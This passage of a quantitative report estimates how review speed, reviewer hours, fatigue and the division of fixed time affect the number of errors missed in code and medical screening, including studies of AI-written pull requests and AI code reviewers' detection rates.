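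Medical researchers tested speed more directly in a pilot experiment at a teaching hospital. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 readings to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed. If the two sets contained equally many abnormalities, doubling the speed multiplied the miss probability by 2.7, which corresponds to an average ε of 1.4. This estimate is very rough because there were so few misses. Treating the 60 readings at each speed as independent gives a 95 percent interval for ε from about 0.2 to 2.7.

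Records of everyday work do not show more errors at faster reading speeds. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans that radiologists had misread with scans they had read correctly. The misread CT scans had taken 25.8 minutes on average and the others 25.0. Lazic, who presented the results, argued that using past records avoids the distortion that comes from radiologists knowing they are in an experiment. But radiologists who work at their own pace can spend longer on the scans they are most likely to misread, which would hide an effect of speed. The samples were also small, with 27 CT examinations, and times varied by about 16 minutes either way, so a difference of several minutes could have gone undetected.

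According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that many papers on the subject generalise from a few radiologists reading a few scans. The CT experiment is open to the same objection. It also tested radiologists who were told to double their pace, and the results may differ for those who are naturally fast.

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) reports a longer trial, in which three laboratory screeners checked cervical smears for signs of cancer over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and finally toward individual targets about 15 percent higher. Other staff rescreened every slide. From the first phase to the last, average output rose from 88 slides a day to 118, time per slide fell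 from 5.0 minutes to 3.7, and the false-negative rate rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent.

These figures give an ε of about 2. The estimate is based on only 11 missed cases in the first phase and 21 in the last, and its interval runs from just below zero to about 4.5. The rescreeners would have missed some abnormal slides too. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches only 30 percent of what the original screener missed. Tripling the misses to allow for this lowers ε only to about 1.8, because the correction applies to both phases. The phases always came in the same order, so fatigue and changes in the mix of slides could also have contributed.

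A computer picked out 22 areas on each slide for the screeners to examine. In interviews afterwards, the screeners said that under pressure they stopped glancing outside those areas and needed stronger signs of abnormality before checking the whole slide by hand. Because hurry changed their decisions as well as their search, the ceiling c in the model can fall with speed, although the earlier curve treats it as fixed. Some of the findings they gave up were probably false alarms. Among slides with borderline abnormalities, the share that tested positive for the virus linked to cervical cancer rose from 48 to 59 percent. Something similar may have happened in another radiology experiment, in which 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under pressure.

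At slow speeds, accuracy may stop depending on workload. In an overview of the subject, Elsheikh describes a comparison of earlier studies in which workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day, but performance was worse above about 100. A detection ceiling produces this pattern of flat accuracy followed by a decline. The screeners in the eight-week trial told the researchers that they could not routinely work at the faster speeds later in the trial, so reviewers in a short experiment may work faster than they could for months.

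### AI-written work

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of AI-written work while giving people the same amount of time to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and how readily they trust automated output. A direct test would give each reviewer four hours and randomly assign them 400, 800, 1,600 or 3,200 lines of AI-written code whose errors the researchers had identified by some means other than review.

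The closest experiment varied the effort of AI reviewers rather than human ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models judge proposed bug fixes, 55 wrong and 35 correct, at different effort settings. All three caught more of the wrong fixes at higher effort. Opus, one of the three, made most of its gain between low and medium effort, which fits diminishing returns. But the code stayed the same length across settings, and computing effort can't stand in for human reading time.

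Records from real projects don't show how review speed affects the number of errors missed. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per thousand lines fell both in pull requests with signs of AI use and in those without. The fall in pull requests without such signs suggests that busier reviewers are giving less attention to everything, but nobody recorded how long they read or what they missed. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also added new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general and not especially busy with repairs. He and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because they could not trace a fix to the change that made it necessary. The result also compares AI code with other code, so it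 doesn't isolate the effect of review speed.

### The range of the miss elasticity

The next table lists the values of ε that these results imply. All of them were calculated for this report from published averages and slopes.

| Evidence | Change in speed | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews in Paulk's course data | Around 200 lines an hour | 0.2–0.4 |
| The same reviews | Around 400 lines an hour | 0.1–0.2 |
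| Design reviews in the same data | Around 200 lines an hour | 0.2–0.3 |
| Maintenance project in Paulk | Above and below 250 lines an hour | No harm from speed visible |
| Requirements review, Mäntylä and colleagues | About 1.4 times as fast | 0.1–0.25, if a quarter to a half of errors found |
| CT scans | Twice as fast | 1.4 |
| Cervical smears, Elsheikh and colleagues | About a third faster | 2.0 |

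The medical values are much higher mainly because the readers missed so few errors at their normal speed. In code review, where reviewers miss half of the errors at 200 lines an hour, a 17-point rise in the miss rate, like the one in the CT experiment, would increase misses by only a third. Work that reviewers normally check very accurately may therefore have an ε above 1.

For ordinary code read at about 200 lines an hour, the evidence fits a range of 0 to 0.5 and best supports 0.2 to 0.4. With fixed hours and constant error density, the narrower range puts E between 1.2 and 1.4 at that speed. If a reviewer with four hours misses half of the 32 errors in an 800-line program, Paulk's slopes imply that the same reviewer would miss 35 to 38 of the 64 errors in a 1,600-line program in the same time, compared with 32 if speed had no effect.

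Paulk's chart of code reviews ends at about 50 lines an hour, and there are no usable data on slower reviews, so nobody has measured whether days of study would raise detection above the apparent ceiling. The lack of data on fast reviews matters more for long work. Paulk's averages combine all reviews above 200 lines an hour, and the Cisco data extend past 1,000 lines an hour but include only the errors found. None of these studies separately reports the share of errors caught at 500, 800 or 2,000 lines an hour. For a 3,200-line program read in four hours, the earlier estimates of 22 percent detection (under random search with a ceiling) and 8 percent (if each line takes three seconds just to read) are both still possible.

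## How reviewer hours respond to longer and more plentiful work

Reviewers have to read faster only when their hours grow more slowly than the work. The exponent s describes how hours respond to length, with s = 0 if hours stay fixed and s = 1 if they grow in proportion to it. Hardly anyone has recorded reading time while the amount of work changed, so most of the evidence on s is indirect.

### One artifact's hours and a team's hours

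The budget B belongs to one piece of work, but reviewers usually divide their time among many. Suppose a team has H hours a week for N pull requests of L lines each and shares the hours out evenly. Each pull request gets H/N hours, so the review rate is NL/H, and the team misses

dNL · m(NL/H)

errors a week. Doubling the number of pull requests has the same effect on this total as doubling their length. A team with 40 hours for 20 pull requests of 200 lines reads 100 lines an hour. If it receives 40 such pull requests, or 20 of 400 lines, it has to read 200 lines an hour. A rule that keeps every pull request short therefore doesn't stop reviewers from speeding up, and they can miss more errors in a 200-line change simply because more changes are waiting.

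At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests became both more numerous and longer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, their number grew 3.1-fold and their median size rose from 35 lines to 61, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the average size grew in the same proportion as the median, reviewers faced about 5.4 times as many lines. The earlier estimate of s for this firm, 0.36, was based on the number of pull requests. Using lines instead lowers it to about 0.24, again assuming that each reviewer's hours stayed the same. With a miss elasticity of 0.3, E would then be 1.23, close to the 1.30 that fixed hours would give.

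Reviewers may now spend slightly more time reviewing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week. Thirty-two percent said reviewing interfered with their other duties more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 21 percent said less often, a difference that could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that reviewers were rushed. Forty-seven percent said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19 percent said they did so less often, and 56 percent found it harder to keep up, while 22 percent found it easier. Only about 9 percent of the developers invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

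Scientific programmers spend less time on review. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84 percent of respondents spent at most five hours a week on it, much as in an earlier survey, although 29 percent typically reviewed large or very large changes. Estimating s requires tracking the same people's hours as their workload grows, which neither survey did.

### Preparation and length at Lucent

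The best data on hours for individual pieces of work come from Lucent's optical networking centre in Nuremberg, where Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews. They used path analysis, a set of regressions that separates a variable's direct effect from its effect through another variable. Longer code can directly raise the number of errors found because it contains more of them. It can also raise the number indirectly if reviewers put in more preparation effort, measured as their combined hours.

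| Type of review | Reviews | Size to effort | Effort to errors found | Size to errors found, direct | Size to errors found, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 145 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Design | 94 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Code | 101 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

For code, the indirect route contributes about 0.16 (0.29 × 0.56), and the direct route contributes 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Preparation predicted the number of errors found better than size did in every type of review.

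The 0.29 path from size to effort is standardised, so it means that code one standard deviation longer received preparation 0.29 standard deviations longer, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The exponent s compares percentage changes instead, and it equals 0.29 only if lengths and hours were equally spread out on that scale. If lengths varied twice as much as hours, s would be about 0.14, and if they varied half as much, it would be about 0.57.

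The published ranges allow a rough conversion to s. Preparation usually took between 2 and 8 hours, the median code component had 1,450 lines, and most had fewer than 3,420. If these figures mark quartiles, s was roughly 0.2. That would still describe how hours differ between reviews, not how they change when one piece of work grows. The analysis also doesn't separate new code from modified code, a difference that Laitenberger and colleagues suspected could explain much of the remaining variation. A team checking only 100 changed lines in a 3,000-line component could reasonably spend little time on it, which would make s look too low.

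The model predicts the stronger link with effort when reviewers read fast. The number of errors found is dL · p(L/B). If reading one percent faster lowers the detection probability by η percent, one percent more hours raises the number found by η percent, and one percent more lines raises it by 1 − η percent. Under random search with k = 300, η is 0.16 at 100 lines an hour and 0.82 at 800, so the number found depends mainly on the amount of code at the slower speed and on hours at the faster one. The detection ceiling doesn't affect η, because it scales the detection probability equally at every speed.

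Lucent's reviewers seem to have read fast. Most reviews had three reviewers. If each read all 1,450 lines of a typical component, they averaged about 540 lines an hour each when their combined preparation time was 8 hours, and about 2,200 when it was 2 hours. Over that range η is 0.75 to 0.93, so the number of errors found would have nearly levelled off as length grew if hours stayed fixed.

This doesn't prove that the reviewers ran short of time. If longer components had fewer errors per line, length would also be a weak predictor of the number of errors found. Finding errors may have made preparation take longer.

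Laitenberger and colleagues also concluded that effort rises with size only up to a plateau. However, they fitted a power curve, which rises more and more slowly but never stops rising, so it can show diminishing returns but not a plateau. They attributed the plateau to fatigue rather than to a cap on the number of reviewers, because a cap didn't fit what they knew of the company, but the study did not measure fatigue.

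### Waiting time is not reading time

Pull-request records seem to be a much larger source of data on s, since each has a size and timestamps. *DeputyDev* (2025), an evaluation of an AI code-review assistant, compared lines changed with review time in three groups of pull requests and found correlations of 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052. If review time meant hours of reading, these correlations would suggest that reviewers spent hardly more time on long changes than on short ones.

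Most of the recorded time may be waiting, though. Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on a short change and two on a long one, but each sits in a queue for anything from an hour to three days. The reading time doubles, yet the correlation between size and total time would be close to zero. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) describes conflicting results from earlier studies and a similar confusion of terms. The widely cited conclusion that shorter pull requests get faster reviews rests on the time between their opening and closing. Such data can show whether authors wait longer for a decision on long changes, but they can't give s.

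### Human review after AI multiplied the code

At the firm studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell, from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the extra work quickly, but the firm did not record reading time.

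Whether more errors got through depends partly on how many the automated reviewers caught. Suppose people catch half of the errors in the pull requests they review, and errors are spread evenly. The drop in coverage then lowers the share of all errors that people catch from 44.5 percent to 34 percent. To keep the overall miss rate from rising, automated reviewers would have to catch about 23 percent of the errors that people missed in the pull requests covered by automated review. If hurried people caught only 30 percent instead of half, the automated reviewers would have to catch about 43 percent. Anthropic estimates that its own automated review service would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which falls between these two values.

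He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. If reverts tracked missed errors, the errors would have grown more slowly than the work, contrary to what the model predicts for hurried review. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and prefers undoing the change to repairing it. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss defects and incidents, so the result is weak evidence about errors that remain hidden.

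Human comments per line have fallen sharply in AI research projects. Bodkin and colleagues report an average of 3.96 human comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the average was 1.82 for pull requests with no detected AI use and 1.44 for those with detected AI use. Readers can also calculate comments per pull request, because the tables give the number of reviewed pull requests and the lines in them.

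| Human-reviewed pull requests | Average lines | Comments per thousand lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

The comment rate fell mostly because pull requests got longer, and partly because each received fewer comments. In June 2026, pull requests with detected AI use were 28 percent longer than those without, but received the same number of comments on average. If the number of comments reflects reading time, reviewers spent about the same time on each pull request regardless of its length, and s would be near zero.

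Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewer time. The line counts include generated files that nobody needs to read closely. According to *Does Order Matter?*, a comment may also concern style or ask for clarification, so it doesn't always mean the reviewer found an error. The set of projects also changed, but that explains little of the decline, since the rate for pull requests without detected AI use still fell from 4.04 to 2.11 in the 332 repositories active throughout the study.

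The change in which projects are in the data matters more for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. In the repositories active throughout, people reviewed 44 percent in June 2026. Much of the apparent decline in human review therefore came from projects that entered the data later.

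Reviewers may also become less critical with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. When the reviews were ranked by how many the reviewer had already done, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, even though the median size of the pull requests barely changed.

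The last tenth probably comes mostly from the busiest reviewers, so the 14.5-point rise may partly reflect differences between reviewers. Comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a longer queue followed by less active reading, though they did not observe reading time.

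Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. The main alternative is that the agents improved, as all four agents they compared received updates during the study. Better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change and has little to write. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but this also fits either explanation. Choosing between them would require knowing how many errors the approved code contained.

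Snapshots can also overstate how much AI authorship affects human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests received no review and that only AI reviewed 59 percent of the rest, so people took part in reviewing about 16 percent of the total. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, however, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones. The low overall figure seems to reflect which projects receive AI-written code. People were also less involved than these shares suggest, because about a quarter of their comments on AI-written pull requests in the shared repositories were instructions to an AI agent.

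None of these studies counted the errors that reviewers missed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) comes closer, comparing 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Defects were more likely to escape when the reviewer had done more reviews in total and when the change touched more directories, and less likely when the review took longer to complete. The researchers recommend balancing workloads to avoid fatigue. But a high total can reflect many years of reviewing rather than a heavy recent workload, and the most active reviewers may receive the most difficult changes.

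### Tiredness within a sitting

Extra hours are worth less if the reviewer spends them tired. Suppose that an hour's usefulness decays during a sitting as e^(−t/T), where t is the time since the reviewer began and T sets how quickly they tire. Adding up the usefulness of every moment from 0 to B gives

useful hours = T(1 − e^(−B/T)).

A single sitting is never worth more than T fresh hours, however long it lasts. If T is 2 hours, the reviewer's usefulness halves after 83 minutes. One hour of review is worth 0.79 fresh hours, four hours in one sitting are worth 1.73, and eight are worth 1.96. Four separate one-hour sittings are worth 3.15 if the reviewer recovers fully between them.

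Missed errors can then grow superlinearly even when a manager allows hours in proportion to length. A one percent longer sitting adds only x/(e^x − 1) percent more useful time, where x = B/T. With constant error density,

E = 1 + (1 − x/(e^x − 1)) · ε,

where ε is the miss elasticity at the effective pace, lines divided by useful hours. The fraction is close to 1 for a short sitting, so E is close to 1, and close to 0 for a long one, so E approaches the value it would have with fixed hours.

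The next table allows one reviewer hour for every 200 lines and sets T = 2. As before, it uses 40 errors per thousand lines and random search with k = 300 and c = 0.7.

| Lines | Hours allowed | Useful hours, one sitting | Missed, one sitting | Missed, one-hour sittings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.79 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.26 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 800 | 4 | 1.73 | 21.3 | 16.5 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 1.96 | 50.2 | 33.0 |

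When a reviewer checks all the code in one sitting, eight times as much code leaves about twelve times as many missed errors, an average exponent of 1.20. Missed errors grow only in proportion to the amount of code if the reviewer splits the work into separate sittings. But when the total hours are fixed and the reviewer always spends them in one sitting, tiredness reduces the useful hours by the same amount at every length, which has the same effect as giving the reviewer fewer hours.

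The table leaves out the time a reviewer needs after a break to remember where they were and how the code fits together. Suppose this takes ten minutes at the start of each sitting, during which the reviewer does no useful work but doesn't tire. With T = 2, the reviewer gets the most useful work done per hour by then reviewing for about 46 minutes. If remembering takes half an hour, the best reviewing time is about 76 minutes. Work that is hard to get back into, such as a long proof, may therefore justify longer sittings even though the reviewer tires at the same rate.

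The value of T is a guess. *First Come First Served* reports that reviewers were less likely to detect errors in the last file shown. This could be because they were tired, or because they had decided they had done enough and skimmed the rest.

### The 60-to-90-minute rule

Programmers often hear that they should stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. One source of the rule, the Cisco article in CM Crossroads, mistakenly derives a one-hour limit from its other two recommendations, at most 400 lines at a time and at most 400 lines an hour. Under the speed limit, reviewing 400 lines takes at least an hour, but it may take longer. A reviewer who spends four hours on them, at 100 lines an hour, follows both recommendations.

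The article adds that Cisco's data and many other studies support the one-hour limit, and that performance at any demanding activity starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes. It gives no measurements to support either claim and refers readers to a book for the full evidence.

*Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) includes a chart in which reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes until roughly the one-hour mark, when the rate drops suddenly. The chart cites "Dunsmore 2000", which a bibliography published by O'Reilly identifies as a conference paper by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood. Judging by its title, the paper is mainly about inspecting object-oriented code whose related parts lie far apart, rather than fatigue.

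A drop in new finds is also weak evidence of tiredness when everyone reviews a fixed piece of code. Someone who reads 100 lines at 100 lines an hour finishes in an hour. By then they have found the easy errors, so they would find new ones more slowly even if they weren't tired.

*Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) calls one hour ideal for a formal meeting and two hours the maximum, citing reviewers' limited attention spans, but gives no supporting data. These limits also may not apply to someone reading alone, who can pause at any time.

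The rule may still be about right, since a reviewer who tires and needs a moderate amount of time to get started would do best with sittings of about that length. To test it, a researcher could give reviewers new code of equal difficulty after an hour of reviewing without a break. If they found errors as quickly as in the first hour, the drop in the chart would be due to having fewer errors left to find. If they remained slow, the drop would be due to tiredness, and their rate of decline would give an estimate of T.

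## How to divide fixed hours across lines and reviewers

A reviewer with four hours for a 3,200-line program can read all of it at 800 lines an hour or a quarter of it at 200 lines an hour. The better plan is the one that finds more errors. At a rate of r lines an hour, a reviewer finds d · r · p(r) errors an hour on average, where d is the number of errors per line and p(r) is the fraction of errors the reviewer catches at that rate. If the number found per hour keeps rising with speed, the reviewer should spread the hours over every line. If it peaks at some speed, the reviewer should never read faster than that, even if some lines go unread.

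### Reading everything or reading part

Under random search, each extra second spent on a line adds less to the chance of finding an error there than the second before it. When every line is equally likely to contain an error, moving some time from a line that has had more to one that has had less therefore raises the expected number of errors found, so it is best to spend the same time on every line.

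McCann's linear formula instead favors reading only some of the lines. Under that formula, a reviewer who spends less than 2.7 seconds on a line finds nothing there, so very thin coverage wastes the hours. Four hours of review finds the most errors at 2,667 lines, or about 667 lines an hour. Reading only that much finds 53.3 errors, compared with 51.2 from reading all 3,200 lines.

The time a reviewer needs to understand the code is another reason to review only part of it. With a ceiling and the three seconds of reading time per line assumed earlier, the best speed is about 340 lines an hour. At that speed, the reviewer covers about 1,360 lines and finds about 18 errors, compared with about 11 from reading everything. The next table shows the errors found under each assumption, with k = 300, c = 0.7 and 40 errors per thousand lines.

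| Lines read, out of 3,200 | Lines per hour | Random search with ceiling | Same, with three seconds to read each line | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 44.8 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 52.8 |
| 3,200 | 800 | 28.0 | 10.5 | 51.2 |

At ordinary speeds, the evidence favours reading everything, even if that means reading faster. In Paulk's course data, programmers caught about half of the errors in their code at 200 lines an hour, and the fitted slopes imply 40 to 45 percent at 400. An hour at the faster speed therefore finds 60 to 80 percent more errors. If the number of errors found per hour peaks at some speed for that kind of work, that speed must be above 400 lines an hour, beyond the range of good measurements.

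When an error involves two separate passages, whether to read everything or only part of the work depends on where related passages are. In the earlier example where every error is of this kind, reading all 3,200 lines in four hours finds about 13 of the 128 errors. Reading one half at 400 lines an hour finds about 18 if related passages are always in the same half. If they can be anywhere, it finds only about 9, because three quarters of the pairs have at least one passage in the unread half. A reviewer who can't read everything should therefore pick a fairly self-contained part, such as one module and the code that calls it.

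Partial coverage also changes how missed errors grow. Once the program is longer than the reviewer can cover at the best speed, the number found stops changing and each additional line adds d missed errors. Under McCann's formula,

U = 0.04L − 53.3 for programs longer than 2,667 lines.

This is a straight line with slope d and a negative intercept, so U still grows more than in proportion to length. E is 1.71 at 3,200 lines and 1.26 at 6,400. The benefit of leaving lines unread also grows, from only two errors at 3,200 lines to 34 at 4,800, where the reviewer would find 53 errors by reading part of the program and 19 by reading all of it.

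### When some parts contain more errors

Search theory has a rule for dividing effort when errors are spread unevenly, as they usually are. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) restates a version that Stone published in 1975. The searcher puts each bit of effort where it adds most to the chance of success. Once the available effort is used up, a little more would help equally in every place already searched, and less in any place that received none.

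For review, suppose that part i of a program has Aᵢ lines, error density dᵢ and hᵢ hours of attention. Under random search with a ceiling, one more hour there finds errors at the rate

c · k · dᵢ · e^(−k·hᵢ/Aᵢ).

The reviewer should divide the hours so that this rate is equal in every part that gets any time. For example, a 1,600-line program might have 60 errors per thousand lines in its first half and 20 per thousand in its second. With k = 300, c = 0.7 and four hours, the best split is about 3.5 hours for the first half and 0.5 for the second. This split finds 26.5 of the 64 errors, while an even split finds 23.6.

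The best split sometimes gives the cleaner half no time. In this example, that happens when the whole budget is under 2.9 hours, or when the first half has more than about 4.5 times the error density of the second. Forrest gives the same solution for a search region divided into parts, ranking the parts by density multiplied by how much ground the searcher can sweep. The equivalent of that second factor in review is k, so a part that is slow to check ranks lower for the first hour than its error density alone suggests. When some errors do more harm than others, density times average harm replaces density.

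Hong's plan also fixes the order of work, so that the searcher has done as well as possible whenever the search stops. The reviewer in the example should spend the first 2.9 hours on the denser half alone. By then the recognisable errors left there are as sparse as those in the other half, so the remaining time should be split equally between the two. If a meeting cuts the review short after two hours, the reviewer has spent both hours on the denser half, where they were most useful.

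The rule requires each extra unit of effort to yield less than the last. This condition fails when a reviewer needs time to understand a line before checking it. Half an hour for 800 lines allows 2.25 seconds per line, less than the three seconds of reading time assumed earlier, so the reviewer would find nothing in the cleaner half. Even under plain random search, ignoring that half loses few errors, because a reviewer who spends all four hours on the denser half finds 26.1.

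Targeting does little to slow the growth of missed errors. If both halves double in length and the budget stays at four hours, all four should go to the denser half. U rises from 37.5 to 92.5 with the best plan and from 40.4 to 100 with even coverage, so E averages about 1.3 in both cases.

#### When the ranking is wrong

The reviewer has to guess which half is denser in errors. Hong points out that a searcher's beliefs about where a target lies are always subjective, and so are a reviewer's beliefs about errors. The next table shows how many errors each split finds when the reviewer guesses correctly, when the halves are equally dense, and when the other half is denser.

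| Hours on suspect half / other half | Suspicion right | No difference | Suspicion backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 / 2.0 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 2.7 / 1.3 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 20.1 |
| 3.5 / 0.5 | 26.5 | 20.2 | 13.9 |
| 4.0 / 0.0 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 8.7 |

Compared with an even split, the 3.5-hour split finds about 3 more errors when the reviewer is right about which half has more errors, and about 10 fewer when the reviewer is wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, the reviewer has to be right at least 77 percent of the time for the 3.5-hour split to beat an even one. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time would plan with average densities of 50 and 30 errors per thousand lines, which gives the 2.7-hour split and finds 24.3 errors on average.

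Past bug reports can help rank code for review, but they show where people found errors, which depends partly on where they looked. A team that relies on them may keep sending reviewers back to code they have already checked well. To guard against this, reviewers can read a small random sample of the supposedly clean code and change the plan if they find many errors.

### One reviewer or two

A manager can give all four hours to one person or two hours each to two people. If the two people each read a different half of an 800-line program, they finish sooner, but each reads 200 lines an hour, as one person would, and together they miss the same share of errors.

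If both read everything, each has to read at 400 lines an hour. This helps if they can recognise different errors. With k = 300 and c = 0.7, one person working all four hours misses 46 percent of the errors. Two people with the same blind spots also miss 46 percent, because under random search two hours from each cover the text as well as four hours from one. If their blind spots are independent, neither can recognise 9 percent of the errors, and together they miss 40 percent.

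The benefit of independent blind spots fades as the program gets longer. The total is four hours in every row of the next table.

| Lines | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two, independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.4 of 16 | 3.3 |
| 800 | 14.6 of 32 | 12.7 |
| 1,600 | 40.4 of 64 | 39.0 |
| 3,200 | 100.0 of 128 | 99.2 |

In a long program, lack of time causes most of the misses, and adding a second reviewer without adding hours can't fix that. Between 400 and 3,200 lines, E averages 1.41 for the single reviewer and 1.63 for the pair. The pair misses fewer errors at every length, but its advantage shrinks as the program gets longer.

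Two reviewers also each have to spend time understanding the code. With three seconds of reading time per line, one reviewer misses 50 percent of the errors in the 800-line program, while two with independent blind spots miss 52 percent. When two reviewers have the same blind spots but one works faster, all the hours should go to the faster one.

The closest industrial test is the experiment on the Lucent compiler project mentioned earlier, reported in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). Porter, Siy and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 88 inspections one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers each. Overall, these choices had no significant effect on the number of defects found per line.

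Single reviewers found fewer defects per line than pairs did, while teams of four did no better than pairs. The project stopped using single reviewers after they had done only seven inspections. Most of the project's defect-rich code came early, when single reviewers were still in use, so cleaner code probably doesn't explain why they found fewer defects.

Hours in the experiment rose with the number of reviewers. Inspections with four reviewers took significantly more person-hours than those with two, and those with two took more than those with one. The results suggest that extra hours added little when they went to a third and fourth reviewer. Porter and colleagues found no difference in the number of defects detected by one team of two and two separate teams of one. This comparison is the most relevant to a fixed budget, because effort depended on the total number of reviewers and not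 on how many teams they formed.

They also report that reviewers rarely found the same defects while preparing, with a median overlap of zero. This doesn't show that their blind spots differed, because each piece of code had few defects to find. A typical piece had about 300 lines, and inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or between three and four per piece. Two people who each find one or two of these will often have none in common, even if they can recognise exactly the same errors.

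Four reviewers found no more defects in total than two did, which is puzzling if each reviewer was finding different ones. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams dismissed more of the reported issues in their meetings, possibly including some real defects. Choosing the right reviewers probably matters more than how many there are. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports that team structure explained only about 2 percent of the variation in defects found, while the code and the reviewers explained about 50 percent.

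### An automated first pass

Automated review can lower d before a person opens the file. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, it already covers more pull requests than human review does. A tool that catches half of the errors at random halves both d and U. For an 800-line program and a four-hour review, that cuts missed errors from 14.6 to 7.3.

A tool may instead catch mainly the errors that people would find anyway. Suppose it catches half of all errors, and the reviewer could have recognised every one of them. The errors that the reviewer can't recognise then rise from 30 percent of the original errors to 60 percent of those remaining, and the review leaves 11.0 errors instead of 7.3. The difference is proportionally smaller in a 3,200-line program, with 56 errors left instead of 50, because a hurried reviewer would have missed most of the recognisable errors too.

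AI reviewers and people catch some of the same errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI agents 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its top five comments, at about three dollars per review. The best result for a model from five months earlier was 47.7 percent. Opus 5 caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed.

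Of 100 such bugs, half caught by people and half missed, the agent would leave 28. People would catch about 10 of those, or 36 percent, compared with 50 percent of the full set. Together, people and the agent would miss 18 bugs, compared with 14 if their catches were unrelated. The agent therefore leaves harder errors, but it still removes nearly two thirds of those that people alone would miss. The equal split comes from how Yang and colleagues built the test, which does not include bugs that nobody ever found.

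Other tests give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 changes with known defects, and the best systems caught about a third. When the two GPT-5 models criticised and revised their own reviews, they caught nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones, so the remaining errors may be less severe as well as fewer.

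Tools also do worse on errors that have survived an earlier check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested AI reviewers on 55 wrong bug fixes that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45 percent of them at high effort, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 accepted 51 percent. These rates may be too high, because for 32 of the fixes the original request may not have required the behaviour they got wrong.

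#### Length affects tools too

Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an agent catching a bug fell by about 41 percent for each standard deviation increase in change size, measured on a logarithmic scale. If an agent would catch a bug 72 percent of the time, it would catch it 60 percent of the time in a change one standard deviation larger. The agent would then miss 40 percent of such bugs instead of 28 percent, so the human reviewer would face more bugs per line in longer changes even if the original density were the same. Part of the drop may come from counting only the top five comments, since a larger change probably contains more bugs to fit into those five.

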